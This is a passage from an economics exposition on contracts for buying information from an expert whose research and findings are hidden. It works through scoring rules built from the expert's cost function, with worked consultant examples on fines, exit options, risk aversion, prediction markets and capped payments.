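These distortions can change what a client concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a study of gender and competition in which people add numbers against the clock, then estimate their chance of having come first in a group of four. When participants did not see the payment numbers, women's estimates were 15 percentage points lower than those of men who performed equally well. When participants saw the payment numbers, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap shrank because the men had held more extreme beliefs and the payment rule made their reports less extreme. The two groups had only 74 and 68 people, so the size of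 the effect is uncertain.

The result deserves more follow-up work than it has had. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle, which checks the calculations but not whether new people behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, aimed to recruit 140 new participants at a conference but recruited only eight. The best independent support comes from Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, who found larger errors under the lottery-ticket rule than when they asked people for their beliefs and paid nothing for accuracy. Errors were smaller under a rival method, which draws a random number n and gives the participant a bet on the event if his report is above n, and otherwise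 a lottery that wins with probability n.

A client may still have reason to pay for accuracy rather than pay a flat fee. In the urn task there was nothing to find out, so the incentives could only do harm. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee, the lottery-ticket rule and the random-number method when the experimenters supplied the probabilities. But when people had to form their own beliefs, those on a flat fee were the most likely to answer exactly 50 percent, perhaps because they hadn't thought about it. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) found that paying for accuracy changed people's inflation forecasts considerably and reduced their tendency to guess too high.

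Hiding the numbers, which worked best with the urns, is also a poor option for someone buying research. A consultant who knows only that honest reporting is in his interest can't work out how much he would gain from another week of interviews. Danz and colleagues were uneasy about hiding the numbers even in laboratory work, and suggested asking a coarser question with a stronger incentive to answer truthfully. Under the lottery-ticket rule, a consultant who believes 80 percent but reports 70 lowers his chance of winning by one percentage point. If the prize depends on naming the state that occurs, naming the one he thinks less likely lowers it by 60 points. The client then learns only which state he thinks is more likely, which is enough if her decision depends on nothing else.

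## Making the desired experiment the agent's best choice

The quadratic rule made the consultant indifferent among all experiments, and no multiple of it would make the balanced test his only best choice. The firm can fix this by accepting fewer reports. It lets him report 3/4 or 1/4 and nothing else, and pays him what the quadratic rule would, minus a fixed 3/4. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a contract of this kind can buy almost any experiment, even though the principal sees neither what the agent did nor what he found. Their main result rests on these premises:

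- The principal and the agent start from the same prior.
- The agent can run any experiment, so he may choose any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior.
- His cost is posterior-separable, and the function c that prices each belief is smooth and strictly convex.
- Both of them eventually see the true state, and the contract can base payment on it.
- The agent cares only about his average pay.
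- The principal keeps to the contract she offered.

### The payment rule

The principal needs to set payments so that the line resting on the agent's net payoff touches it at the beliefs she wants. The simplest such line is flat, at some height τ.

If the agent's belief is x, a report nets him its expected payment minus κc(x). Suppose she wants the flat line to touch his net payoff from report m at the belief x = m. The expected payment for that report must then equal κc(m) + τ at m, and it must not exceed κc(x) + τ at any other belief x. As under any scoring rule, the expected payment is a straight line in the belief, so it has to be the tangent to κc + τ at m. Reading off the tangent's heights at x = 1 and x = 0 gives the payments in the two states. A report of x therefore pays

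κ[c(x) + (1 − x)c′(x)] + τ if the first state is true, and

κ[c(x) − x c′(x)] + τ if the second state is true,

where c′(x) is the slope of c. This is the Savage representation with G(x) = κc(x) + τ, so the principal is paying the agent by a proper scoring rule built from his own cost function.

In the running example, κ is 1 and c(x) is (x − 1/2)², so its slope is 2x − 1. The outside option is worth zero, so the firm sets τ to zero. At a belief of 3/4, c is 1/16 and its slope is 1/2. Reporting 3/4 therefore pays 1/16 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/16 if the product succeeds and 1/16 − 3/4 × 1/2 = −5/16 if it fails. Reporting 1/4 swaps the two amounts.

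The consultant receives 3/16 if his report matches the true state and pays 5/16 if it doesn't. After the balanced test, an honest report is right three times in four, so he averages 3/4 × 3/16 − 1/4 × 5/16 = 1/16, which equals the cost of the test. If one unit is worth $16,000, he earns $3,000 when he is right and pays $5,000 when he is wrong, for an average of $1,000, which covers his expenses.

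### Why no other plan does better

Suppose the agent ends up with belief x and reports m, honestly or not. His net payoff is the height of the tangent at x minus the price of his belief:

κ[c(m) + (x − m)c′(m)] + τ − κc(x) = τ − κ[c(x) − c(m) − (x − m)c′(m)].

The last bracket is the gap between the curve c and its tangent at m. Since c is strictly convex, the gap is zero when x = m and positive otherwise. So whatever the agent believes, he nets τ if he reports his true belief and less than τ if he reports anything else.

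Any plan the agent could follow consists of an experiment and a rule for what to report after each result. Its value is an average of payoffs like the one above, each at most τ, so no plan is worth more than τ. Running the requested experiment and reporting honestly gives him τ after every result, so it is a best choice. Because the bound holds for every combination of belief and report, he also can't gain by both changing the experiment and misreporting its results.

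The balanced test is also his only best choice under this contract. A plan worth τ can lead only to beliefs that have a matching report, here 1/4 and 3/4. Bayes plausibility then requires each belief to have probability one half.

With a quadratic cost, the gap is (x − m)². The table shows what the agent would earn from some other plans. The cheap study produces a posterior of 3/4 with probability 1/5 and a posterior of 7/16 with probability 4/5.

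| What the consultant does | Expected payment | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test, honest report | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Trial sale, reporting 1/4 when he believes 1/8 | 0.0875 | 0.0938 | −0.0063 |
| Strict test, reporting 3/4 for 1 and 1/4 for 3/8 | 0.0375 | 0.0625 | −0.0250 |
| Cheap study, reporting 1/4 when he believes 7/16 | −0.0125 | 0.0156 | −0.0281 |
| Nothing, reporting either number | −0.0625 | 0 | −0.0625 |
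| Full revelation, reporting 3/4 for 1 and 1/4 for 0 | 0.1875 | 0.2500 | −0.0625 |
| Balanced test, reporting 3/4 every time | −0.0625 | 0.0625 | −0.1250 |

When the firm could verify his belief and paid 1/16 for either result, a consultant who ran the test netted zero, the same as one who did nothing. Under this contract he must make one of the two reports, and he loses 1/16 on average if he guesses without investigating.

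With n states the proof is the same, except that tangent planes replace tangent lines. If q is the reported list of probabilities and cₖ is the slope of c as the probability of state k rises, the payment in state k is

κ[c(q) + cₖ(q) − Σ over i of qᵢ cᵢ(q)] + τ.

This solves the problem that Savage raised about the game that may end in a tie. Suppose a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely, and that a belief's price is the sum of the squared distances of its three probabilities from 1/3. The questioner wants to know only about ties. She asks for a study that raises the probability of a tie to 2/3 a third of the time and lowers it to 1/6 otherwise, with a win and a loss always equally likely. The formula gives these payments:

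| Reported probability of a tie | Payment after a tie | Payment after a win or a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1/6 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

The respondent's pay is the same after a win as after a loss, so he puts no effort into telling them apart.

### Which experiments she can buy

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that the principal can implement, at a finite cost, any experiment whose posteriors never rule out a state, and that she never needs to ask for more posteriors than there are states. Suppose the firm wanted a study that leads to a posterior of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If it accepted all three reports, the consultant would net τ whether he ran the balanced test or did nothing and reported 1/2. The firm can instead toss a coin itself and hire him for the balanced test only if the coin lands heads. In general, randomising among contracts for simpler experiments costs the principal no more than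 buying the complicated one directly.

It can be harder to induce an experiment that fully reveals the state. The quadratic cost has a finite slope at 0 and 1, so the formula works there, and the contract for full revelation pays 1/4 for a correct report and −3/4 for a wrong one. With the entropy cost and even odds, the formula reduces to κ ln(2x) if the first state is true and κ ln(2(1 − x)) if the second is. This is the logarithmic scoring rule plus a constant, so the fine for reporting certainty and being wrong is infinite.

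No finite fine can make the agent investigate until he is certain. If he stops at a belief of 1 − ε rather than 1, he saves roughly κε ln(1/ε) in costs, while his expected fine rises only in proportion to ε. The saving is larger when ε is small enough, so he always leaves a little doubt. But the firm can get him close to certainty. For a test that is right 999 times in 1,000, it needs a reward of about 0.69κ for a correct report and a fine of about 6.2κ for a wrong one.

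This near miss is typical, as Lipnowski and Ravid (2022) show in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*. An observer who knows a person's information costs but not their payoffs can rule out almost no behaviour. Any behaviour with a finite information cost is either optimal for some payoffs or arbitrarily close to behaviour that is. This helps a principal, because she chooses the payoffs. The result also holds for many costs that are not posterior-separable.

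### What she must fix and what she can choose

In the running example, reporting 3/4 pays 1/2 more than reporting 1/4 if the product succeeds, and 1/2 less if it fails. Only these differences would produce the balanced test. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that, in general, the target posteriors and the cost function determine how much more one report must pay than another in each state. The principal can choose only one number per state, which she adds to the payment for every report in that state. These additions are a bet on the state, which does not affect which experiment the agent prefers.

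To see why the differences can't vary, suppose the consultant adjusts his research so that he reports 3/4 slightly more often when the product is going to succeed. He must then report 1/4 less often in that state, by the same amount. He gains the difference between the two payments after a success. If this gain were more than the extra cost of the adjustment, he would go further, and if it were less, he would adjust in the other direction. The requested experiment can be his best choice only if the gain equals the extra cost.

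With the quadratic cost and two reports, the distance between the posteriors is half the sum of the two payment differences, and the midpoint of the posteriors is the belief at which both reports have the same expected payment. The earlier contract paid 0.6 for correctly predicting success and 0.4 for correctly predicting failure. Its differences summed to 1, and its two predictions had the same expected payment at a belief of 0.4, so the posteriors were 0.15 and 0.65. To buy the trial sale instead, with posteriors of 1/8 and 3/4, the firm needs differences of 45/64 after a success and 35/64 after a failure.

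The firm's freedom to choose one number per state greatly affects how much it pays. Suppose it adds 5/16 to the contract's payments in both states, so that the consultant gets 1/2 for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. The differences between payments stay the same, so he still runs the balanced test, but the firm now pays 3/8 on average instead of 1/16. In this example, a firm that can't fine its consultant has to pay the full 3/8.

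### First-best cost, even if he can leave

If fines are allowed, the principal sets τ equal to the agent's outside option, and her average payment is then exactly the first-best cost.

The problem is harder if the agent can investigate and then leave without reporting. Whitmeyer and Zhang give an example in which the prior is 3/5, reaching a belief x costs 2(x − 3/5)², the outside option is worth 0.65, and the target posteriors are again 1/4 and 3/4. Their first attempt at a contract pays an agent who reports 3/4 1 after a success and 0.0125 after a failure, and pays an agent who reports 1/4 0 after a success and 1.0125 after a failure. An agent who can't leave early runs the requested experiment and nets 0.65 on average. One who can leave does better with a milder experiment that leads to a belief of about 0.52 or 0.77. He takes his outside option at the lower belief and reports 3/4 at the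 higher one, which nets him about 0.66 on average.

The contract fails because it includes a bet on success. The agent nets about 0.71 if he reaches 3/4 but only 0.51 if he reaches 1/4, so he has a reason to leave when the evidence starts to look bad. The principal can cancel the bet by paying 0.155 less after every success and 0.2325 more after every failure. At a prior of 3/5 these changes average to zero. The agent then nets 0.65 at either target posterior, and he can't do better by leaving, because he would get 0.65 minus whatever he had spent on learning. But if he reports 1/4 and the product succeeds, he now owes the principal 0.155, while the first contract had no fines.

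The principal can cancel the bet in every such problem. An agent who leaves with belief x nets v − κc(x), where v is his outside option. This curve is concave and has height v at the prior, where c is zero. The contract's line must never fall below the curve, or he will sometimes leave, and it must have height v at the prior to keep her cost at first-best. Only the tangent at the prior meets both conditions, and one free number per state is exactly enough to produce it. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that a risk-neutral agent who can be fined will run any experiment with interior posteriors at first-best cost, whether or not he can leave after learning.

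A more familiar remedy, selling the project to the agent, generally fails here. An employer who can't observe a risk-neutral worker's effort can sell him the business for a fixed price, and he will then work as hard as she would want. The principal could likewise give the agent everything she earns from her decision and charge him a fixed fee. If he couldn't leave, he would choose the experiment that is best for her. But her earnings usually depend on the state, since launching a successful product may be worth more than avoiding a failure. An agent who can leave before he pays will do so when the less profitable state looks likely. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the sale keeps him at first-best cost only by coincidence, and that an arbitrarily small change in her payoffs can undo this.

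### Why hidden effort is different

An employer can't always get the effort she wants from a salesman. Suppose low, medium and high effort give him a 20, 50 and 80 percent chance of making a sale, and cost him 0, 4 and 6. The employer wants medium effort and pays a bonus for a sale. He prefers medium to low effort only if the bonus is at least 13.33, and medium to high effort only if it is at most 6.67, so no bonus will make him choose medium effort.

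The employer can't induce medium effort because the salesman can get the same result at a lower effort cost. If he tosses a coin and works hard on heads and barely at all on tails, he makes a sale half the time at an average cost of 3. Sekiguchi's *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models* (2001) sets out the general rule, which comes from Hermalin and Katz's *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991). An employer can't induce an action if some random mix of other actions produces every observable result with the same probability as that action, at a lower cost to the agent. Surprisingly, if no such mix exists and she can set pay as high or as low as she likes, some contract will induce the action.

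The consultant can't lower his cost by faking the requested experiment. His reports can contain no more information than he has, so if they match the true state as often as the balanced test's would, he must have learned at least as much as he would have from that test. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that only an experiment at least as informative as the requested one can reproduce its reports in every state. With a posterior-separable cost, a more informative experiment never costs less. For example, the consultant could toss a coin, learn the true state if it lands heads, and guess if it lands tails. He would be right three times in four, as with the balanced test, but his cost would be 1/8 instead of 1/16.

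A set-up cost removes this protection. Suppose the consultant has to rent a laboratory for 1/4 before he can learn anything. The balanced test now costs him 5/16 in all, and full revelation costs 1/2. If he instead flips a coin, finding out the truth on heads and guessing on tails, he spends only 1/4 on average, because he needs the laboratory only half the time. No payment based on his report and the state will then get him to run the balanced test, for the same reason that no bonus gets medium effort from the salesman.

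The contrast with hidden effort therefore seems to depend more on the agent's costs and options than on whether he produces information. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024) reach a similar result for ordinary production in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*. Their worker can choose any probability distribution over levels of output, and his cost is smooth. They prove that the employer can induce every distribution, however many output levels there are. In the simplest case, the worker either makes a sale or doesn't, and he can choose any probability p of a sale at a convex cost. A bonus equal to the slope of his cost curve at p gets him to choose p.

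The employer in their model can set only one number freely, whereas the consultant's client can set one for each state. The worker can shift probability from any level of output to any other, so extra pay for one level changes what he does, but a bonus for success doesn't change what the consultant does.

Private information does create one difference between the salesman and the consultant. Suppose a risk-neutral salesman privately sees how much he has sold and can leave before handing over the proceeds. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that he earns a rent unless his employer settles for the lowest effort. His right to leave protects him as a ban on fines would, so he can profit from luck, while the consultant still can't.

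### What each premise contributes

The common prior affects both which experiment the agent chooses and how much the firm must pay to induce that choice. Suppose the firm thinks success has probability 1/2 but the consultant thinks it has probability 0.8, and that c is the same at either prior. If the firm offers the contract for the balanced test, he reports 3/4 without doing any research and expects to earn 0.0875. If the firm knew his prior, it could design a contract around it, but no contract would be the cheapest. For example, the firm could add a side bet that pays him 10 after a success and charges him 40 after a failure. He expects to gain nothing from this bet, while the firm expects to gain 15, and the firm could always expect to gain more by making the bet larger.

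Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if the agent can choose only from a limited set of experiments, the principal can still buy any of them with interior posteriors at first-best cost. The limit may also give her more freedom in setting payments. For example, if the consultant could choose only the balanced test or no test, she could pay more for a correct report than for a wrong one by any amount from 1/4 upwards, rather than by exactly 1/2.

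Smoothness matters in a similar way. If c has a kink at one of the target beliefs, several lines can touch the graph of c there without crossing it, so the payment differences may vary within a range.

The cost doesn't have to be posterior-separable either, as long as it is convex and smooth. Lipnowski and Ravid show that one can replace such a cost with a posterior-separable one that matches it near the target experiment. Suppose the consultant's total cost is eight times the square of the average price of his beliefs. The balanced test has an average price of 1/16, so it costs 1/32. At that point, a small increase in the average price raises his total cost by the same amount, as before. The same payment differences therefore work, and the firm can lower every payment by 1/32.

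If pay can depend only on the report, the method fails completely, because the consultant will make whichever report pays most. Cases like Xia's, where the firm can base payment on noisy signs of the state, fall in between.

If the agent is risk-averse, the principal can treat the formula's values as utility instead of money, as with any proper scoring rule. But his pay has to vary to give him a reason to learn anything, so she can no longer achieve the first-best cost.

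The contract works only if the principal can commit to it. By the time the state is known, she already has the report and can use it whether or not she pays. She may also want to change the contract earlier. Suppose a risk-averse consultant has reported 3/4 and is waiting to find out whether he will receive 3/16 or owe 5/16. The firm could offer him slightly less than the average of 1/16 for certain, and both would be better off. But a consultant who expects this offer will skip the test, report either number and take the money. A risk-neutral consultant would gain nothing from the exchange, so the firm has no reason to offer it.

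Renegotiation can help when the principal has seen the agent's effort but can't prove it in court. Sekiguchi explains that in Hermalin and Katz's model, the principal then makes a new offer that reflects the effort she saw, and gets, at first-best cost, any action she could have induced. A firm that never saw which test its consultant ran can't make such an offer.

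## What it costs to rule out fines, allow exit or hire a cautious expert

The contract for the balanced test charges the consultant 5/16 whenever his report turns out to be wrong. Few consultants would sign such a contract, and a scout or a junior analyst may not have the money. If the firm can pay but never charge, it must raise its payments, and the consultant keeps the whole increase.

### Paying without fines

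The target experiment fixes how much more one report must pay than another in each state, so the firm chooses only one number per state, which it wants to be as low as possible. Under limited liability, it can lower all the payments in a state together until the smallest reaches zero. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this gives the cheapest contract for any number of states if the agent's outside option is worth little. They credit the two-state version to a 2020 draft of *Procuring Unverifiable Information* (Sharma, Tsakas and Voorneveld, 2025).

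Under the rule, the contract for the balanced test pays 1/2 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one. The firm pays 3/8 on average and the work costs the consultant 1/16, so his rent is 5/16.

Most of this rent comes from the chance of a lucky guess. A consultant who does no research and picks a report at random is right half the time, so he collects 1/4 on average. The firm must make honest work at least as attractive as that. When the firm could fine him, the same guess lost him 1/16.

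The ban on fines cost the firm nothing when it could verify the consultant's belief, since it then bought the balanced test for 1/16 without ever charging him. The firm loses the extra 5/16 because it can neither check what he found nor fine him for being wrong. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent who works on a project of unknown quality over many periods. If the principal can contract on his effort, she reimburses his costs and keeps the whole surplus. If she can charge him, she sells him the project in advance for a price equal to the surplus. She falls short of the first best only when she can do neither.

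The calculation is the same with more than two states. In the game that may end in a tie, the questioner's contract included fines of 3/8 after a tie and 1/2 after a win or a loss. To remove the fines, she adds 3/8 to every payment after a tie and 1/2 to every payment after a win or a loss. A respondent who reports a 2/3 chance of a tie then gets 7/8 if the game is tied, and one who reports a 1/6 chance gets 5/8 if it isn't. She pays 13/24 on average for a study that costs him 1/12.

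### Which experiment is worth buying now

Higher payments also change what the firm should buy. Let S be the distance between the two posteriors, so S is 1/2 for the balanced test and 1 for full revelation. If a test is equally reliable in both states, a correct report has to pay S, and the agent is correct with probability (1 + S)/2. The average payment is therefore

(S + S²)/2.

In the running example, the same formula holds for tests that are more reliable in one state than the other. The posteriors are 5/8 apart in both the trial sale and the strict test, so the firm pays the same for either, although the strict test costs the agent a third less to run.

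| Experiment | Cost to the agent | Payment without fines | Rent | Principal's net, with fines | Principal's net, without fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced test | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 1.438 | 1.125 |
| Trial sale | 0.094 | 0.508 | 0.414 | 1.506 | 1.092 |
| Strict test | 0.0625 | 0.508 | 0.445 | 1.338 | 0.892 |
| Full revelation | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 |

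With fines, the principal does as well as if she could see the experiment and pay for it directly, and she would choose full revelation. Wang (2026), in *Contracting for Information*, treats direct payment as an upper bound on what the principal can achieve when her payments can depend only on the state. Without fines, full revelation costs her 1 and raises her expected earnings by 1, so she gains nothing from it. The strict test leaves her worse off than if she hired nobody.

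The balanced test is now the best experiment she can buy. A test that is equally reliable in both states raises her expected earnings to 1 + S, so after paying the agent she has

1 + S − (S + S²)/2 = 1 + S/2 − S²/2,

which is highest at S = 1/2, where it equals 1.125. A lopsided test with the same S costs her as much and earns her less. Experiments with more than two results can't beat this, because she can always replace them with a lottery over two-result experiments at no extra cost.

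Sharma and colleagues call the expected payment under the cheapest contract the proxy cost of an experiment. They show that it need not be posterior-separable even when the agent's own cost is. The trial sale is an example. If the proxy cost were posterior-separable, it would be an average of prices for beliefs, and the balanced tests imply a price of d + 2d² for a belief at distance d from 1/2. The trial sale would then cost 0.4875, but it costs 0.508. The principal therefore can't find her best experiment by subtracting a price from her payoff at each belief and concavifying, as she could at first-best cost.

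Sharma and colleagues find that a more informative experiment can have a lower proxy cost. This never happens in the running example, where the rent depends only on the two most extreme posteriors and rises as they move apart. It can happen with three or more states, because the report with the largest fine in each state determines how far the principal must raise the payments, and a more informative experiment may replace that report with several others whose fines are smaller. Even so, Sharma and colleagues prove that some best experiment has no more results than there are states, and that the principal can make it the agent's only best choice.

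### When the expert has a good alternative

The consultant's rent shrinks if he could earn something elsewhere. Suppose his outside option is worth 0.2. The firm still pays 3/8 on average for the balanced test, because the payments that make him run it haven't changed, and he still nets 5/16. But he gave up 0.2 to take the job, so his rent is now about 0.11.

The consultant's rent disappears when his outside option reaches 5/16. The first-best cost is then 5/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, which is what the firm was already paying. If his outside option is higher still, the firm has to raise all the payments to attract him, so no payment is negative and the ban on fines no longer matters. The firm now pays only the first-best cost, but it saves nothing, because that cost has risen with the consultant's outside option.

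Whitmeyer and Zhang state the general threshold as a minimum for the ratio v₀/κ, where v₀ is the outside option and κ scales the cost of research. If research became half as expensive, an outside option of 5/32 would be enough for the balanced test. For any experiment that never rules out a state, some outside option is high enough.

Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that if the principal can buy an experiment at first-best cost without fines, she can buy every less informative one at first-best cost too. Less informative experiments need smaller gaps between payments, so the agent's ordinary pay can cover them. If the agent's outside option is worth anything, the principal can buy some experiments at first-best cost, but they may be very weak. With an outside option of 0.05 in the running example, she can buy a test that is equally reliable in both states at first-best cost only if it is right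 no more than about 55 percent of the time.

The firm may ask for more research when the consultant has a better outside option, because it has to pay him well to attract him and can use that pay to reward accuracy. At an outside option of 1/2, the best test of this kind is right about 87 percent of the time.

### When the expert can leave

A consultant may also investigate, dislike what he is finding, and take another job without reporting. Whitmeyer and Zhang's example from the previous section had a prior of 3/5, an outside option of 0.65 and target posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. The principal's first contract had no fines, but an agent who could leave did better with a milder experiment.

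After the requested experiment, the expert has no reason to leave. At a belief of 1/4, an honest report pays him 0.759 on average, and leaving pays 0.65. A principal who checked only whether the expert would stay after each result of that experiment would conclude that the contract works.

The agent gains by planning his exit before he starts. Leaving is worth 0.65 whatever he believes, and reporting 3/4 is worth 0.0125 + 0.9875x at belief x. These are equal at a belief of about 0.646, so the choice between reporting and leaving is a decision problem like the consultant's earlier choice between two predictions. The tangent line touches the two humps at about 0.522 and 0.769, which are equally far from that belief.

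| | Requested experiment, honest reports | Milder experiment, leaving at the lower belief |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors, with probabilities | 3/4 (0.70), 1/4 (0.30) | 0.769 (0.32), 0.522 (0.68) |
| Average income, including the outside option | 0.755 | 0.688 |
| Cost of research | 0.105 | 0.026 |
| Net | 0.650 | 0.662 |

The expert does about a quarter of the research and disappears two times in three. The principal's earlier remedy cost her nothing extra, but it fined the expert 0.155 if he reported 1/4 and a success followed, where previously he would have been paid zero.

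If she can't fine him, she has to leave that payment at zero. Her cheapest remedy is to pay about 0.038 more after every failure, whatever he reported. He is then willing to stay at the lower belief, and he earns a rent of about 0.015. In this example she pays a rent only when she can't fine him and he is free to leave. A ban on fines costs her nothing if he can't leave, since the first contract had no fines, and his freedom to leave costs her nothing if she can fine him.

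For the same reason, letting the expert leave can raise the outside option needed for the firm's cost to return to first-best. To get the consultant to run the trial sale in the running example, the firm would like to fine him 0.3125 if he reports 3/4 and proves wrong, and 0.516 if he reports 1/8 and proves wrong. If he can't leave, the firm can even out the two fines with a bet on the state, and an outside option of 0.414 covers both. If he can leave, he would be tempted to go when he expected to lose the bet, so his outside option has to cover the larger fine, 0.516. For the balanced test the two fines are equal, so letting him leave doesn't raise the outside option needed.

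The agent's outside option may also depend on what he has learned. A consultant who discovers that a product will succeed, for example, might sell the news to a rival. Whitmeyer and Zhang therefore replace the fixed outside option with a value for each belief. The firm must then leave him at least what he could earn by doing the best research for the rival, but the payment differences that induce the requested experiment stay the same.

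### When leaving is the report

So far the principal has wanted the agent to stay. But if she knows how he behaves, she can learn from his departure without paying him. Whitmeyer and Zhang give an example with an entropy cost in which one state has a prior probability of about 0.45. The principal earns 1 if her action matches the state, the agent's outside option is worth 0.05, and his leaving does her no other harm.

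If he always has to report, the best experiment leads to beliefs of about 0.27 and 0.73, and she nets 0.574. She can do slightly better by accepting only one report, "0.73", which pays him 2/3 if it is right and costs him 3/4 if it is wrong. He then investigates less. He reaches a belief of 0.73 about 18 percent of the time, and otherwise ends with a belief of 0.39 and leaves. She nets 0.578, and he nets 0.058 instead of 0.05.

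The principal and the agent both gain because someone else pays the agent after bad news. The arrangement stops being worthwhile if replacing him costs the principal more than his outside option is worth, because she could then pay him the value of that option to stay and report. It suits a firm that can easily find another consultant, though the gain here is less than one percent of what the principal earns.

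### An expert who dislikes risk

Suppose the firm can fine the consultant and he can't leave early, but he is risk averse. He already has 1 unit of money, and his utility is the square root of the money he ends up with, minus the cost of his research. Running the balanced test lowers his utility by 1/16. If the firm could see him run it, a fixed fee of 0.129 would be just enough to make him willing.

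When the firm can't see the expert run the experiment, the payment formula still works if its values are utilities. The expert's utility from money must be 1 + 3/16 after a correct report and 1 − 5/16 after a wrong one, so he receives 0.410 when he is right and pays 0.527 when he is wrong. The firm pays 0.176 on average, about 36 percent more than the first-best fee.

Unlike the consultant who couldn't be fined, this one earns no rent. His average utility after research is 1, the same as if he had turned the job down. The firm pays an additional 0.047, but this only compensates him for risk and leaves him no better off.

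Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that the firm must pay more than the first-best cost for any informative experiment whose posteriors never rule out a state. A risk-averse agent would accept the first-best cost only if his payment were the same in every case, and he would then learn nothing.

The condition about never ruling out a state matters. The table gives the firm's payment in this example for tests that are equally reliable in both states. With square-root utility, the extra payment equals the variance of the expert's utility from money.

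| How often the test is right | Cost in utility | First-best fee | Average payment | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.047 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.346 | 0.403 | 0.058 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 |

A consultant who always learns the truth bears no risk, because he is never wrong and so never pays the fine that keeps him working. A weak test exposes him to risk because luck decides much of his pay. For the test that is right 55 percent of the time, the firm pays 50 percent more than the first-best fee.

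A cautious consultant who can also leave after learning may earn a rent. When the test is lopsided, the firm would like to even out his pay with a bet on the state. With the trial sale, his utility from money averages 1.117 when the product succeeds and 1.070 when it fails, so moving about 0.023 from every success to every failure would reduce his risk. But this bet would give him a reason to leave when success looked likely. The firm does best to make the bet about a third as large and give him a very small rent so that he stays. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that this trade-off holds generally, and that an agent who cannot leave early never gets a rent.

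### Would many small experts help?

A firm might try to avoid the cost of risk by hiring hundreds of people and giving each a tiny stake. People who dislike risk usually care little about very small gambles, because the compensation they need is proportional to the square of the stake. Halving the stake cuts the compensation to a quarter.

Bloedel and Segal (2023), in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, study a principal who can hire a population of experts and use any mechanism that pays them based on their reports and the true state, including multi-round mechanisms. A prediction market achieves the first best if the experts are risk neutral, but if they are risk averse, no mechanism comes close to the first-best cost, however many experts she hires and however little each contributes.

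In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay 1 if an event happens, and the price is a shared forecast. A market for the balanced test could open at a price of 0.50, with each expert in turn buying or selling 0.02 of a ticket. Each purchase raises the price by 0.01, and each sale lowers it by 0.01. The expert trades at the midpoint of the old and new prices. Trading ends when the price reaches 0.25 or 0.75.

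The first expert can do a little research that moves his belief to 0.51 or 0.49, at a cost of 0.0001. If his belief is 0.51, he buys 0.02 of a ticket at 0.505 and expects a profit of 0.02 × (0.51 − 0.505) = 0.0001, which covers his cost. If he trades without research, he expects to lose 0.0001. The next expert starts from the new price and faces the same choice. Reaching 0.25 or 0.75 takes 625 trades on average, so the firm pays 625 × 0.0001 = 0.0625, which is the first-best cost of the balanced test.

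Now suppose that every expert is as cautious as the consultant above and has the same savings. Each stake is tiny, but the compensation for risk and the cost of the research both fall with the square of the stake. Near a price of 0.50, the two therefore remain about equal, as in the first row of the table, however finely the firm divides the job.

| | Fixed fees, if the firm could see the research | Payments for reports and results |
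|---|---|---|
| One cautious expert | 0.129 | 0.176 |
| About 625 cautious experts | 0.125 | 0.185 |

Hiring the crowd would cost slightly less than hiring a single expert if the firm could watch everyone work, but it costs more when the firm can't. A single expert who runs the whole balanced test is right three times in four, whereas each member of the crowd is right only slightly more than half the time.

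Bloedel and Segal trace the inefficiency, under broad conditions, to the combination of hidden research and hidden findings. In the market above, either one alone would be harmless. If the firm could watch the research, it would pay each expert a fixed fee, and he would have no reason to lie about what he found. If it could instead verify each expert's new belief, it could pay him the same small fee whether his belief rose or fell by 0.01, because both results take him the same effort. Either way, his pay wouldn't depend on whether the product succeeded, so he would bear no risk.

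## The strongest incentive to look when payments are capped

Many consultants can't freely choose their experiments. A firm may hand a consultant a file and ask what he makes of it, leaving him to decide only whether to read it. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation. Both sides know which posteriors the file may lead to and how likely each is. The firm can pay the consultant anything from 0 to 1 but can't charge him. It wants the payment rule that makes him willing to put the most effort into reading the file.

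That highest cost, the incentive to look, equals the amount that reading adds to his expected pay. Without a cap the problem would be trivial, because the firm could multiply every payment by a number large enough to make him read the file.

Suppose the file is as informative as the balanced test, so it moves a prior of 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. The incentive to look is then 1/16 under the quadratic rule and 1/4 if the firm pays 1 for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. No rule with payments between 0 and 1 gives more than 1/4.

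### A bet with its kink at the prior

Any proper rule has a convex function G, which gives the expected pay from an honest report at each belief. Two straight lines, one from the left end of this curve to its point at the prior and one from that point to the right end, form a V, possibly a tilted one. The lines lie on or above the curve, so the consultant earns at least as much as before at every posterior, and exactly as much at the prior. Their slopes lie between the slopes of the old curve at its ends, so every payment stays within the permitted range. The firm therefore loses nothing by using a V with its kink at the prior.

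The incentive also depends on how sharply the V bends. Let k be the difference between its two slopes. The two reports' payments then differ by k(1 − p) after a success and by kp after a failure, where p is the prior. Neither difference can exceed 1, so k can be at most 1/max(p, 1 − p). The incentive to look is k times the average rise of the posterior above the prior, counting falls as zero:

Σ over s of τ(s) max(qₛ − p, 0) / max(p, 1 − p).

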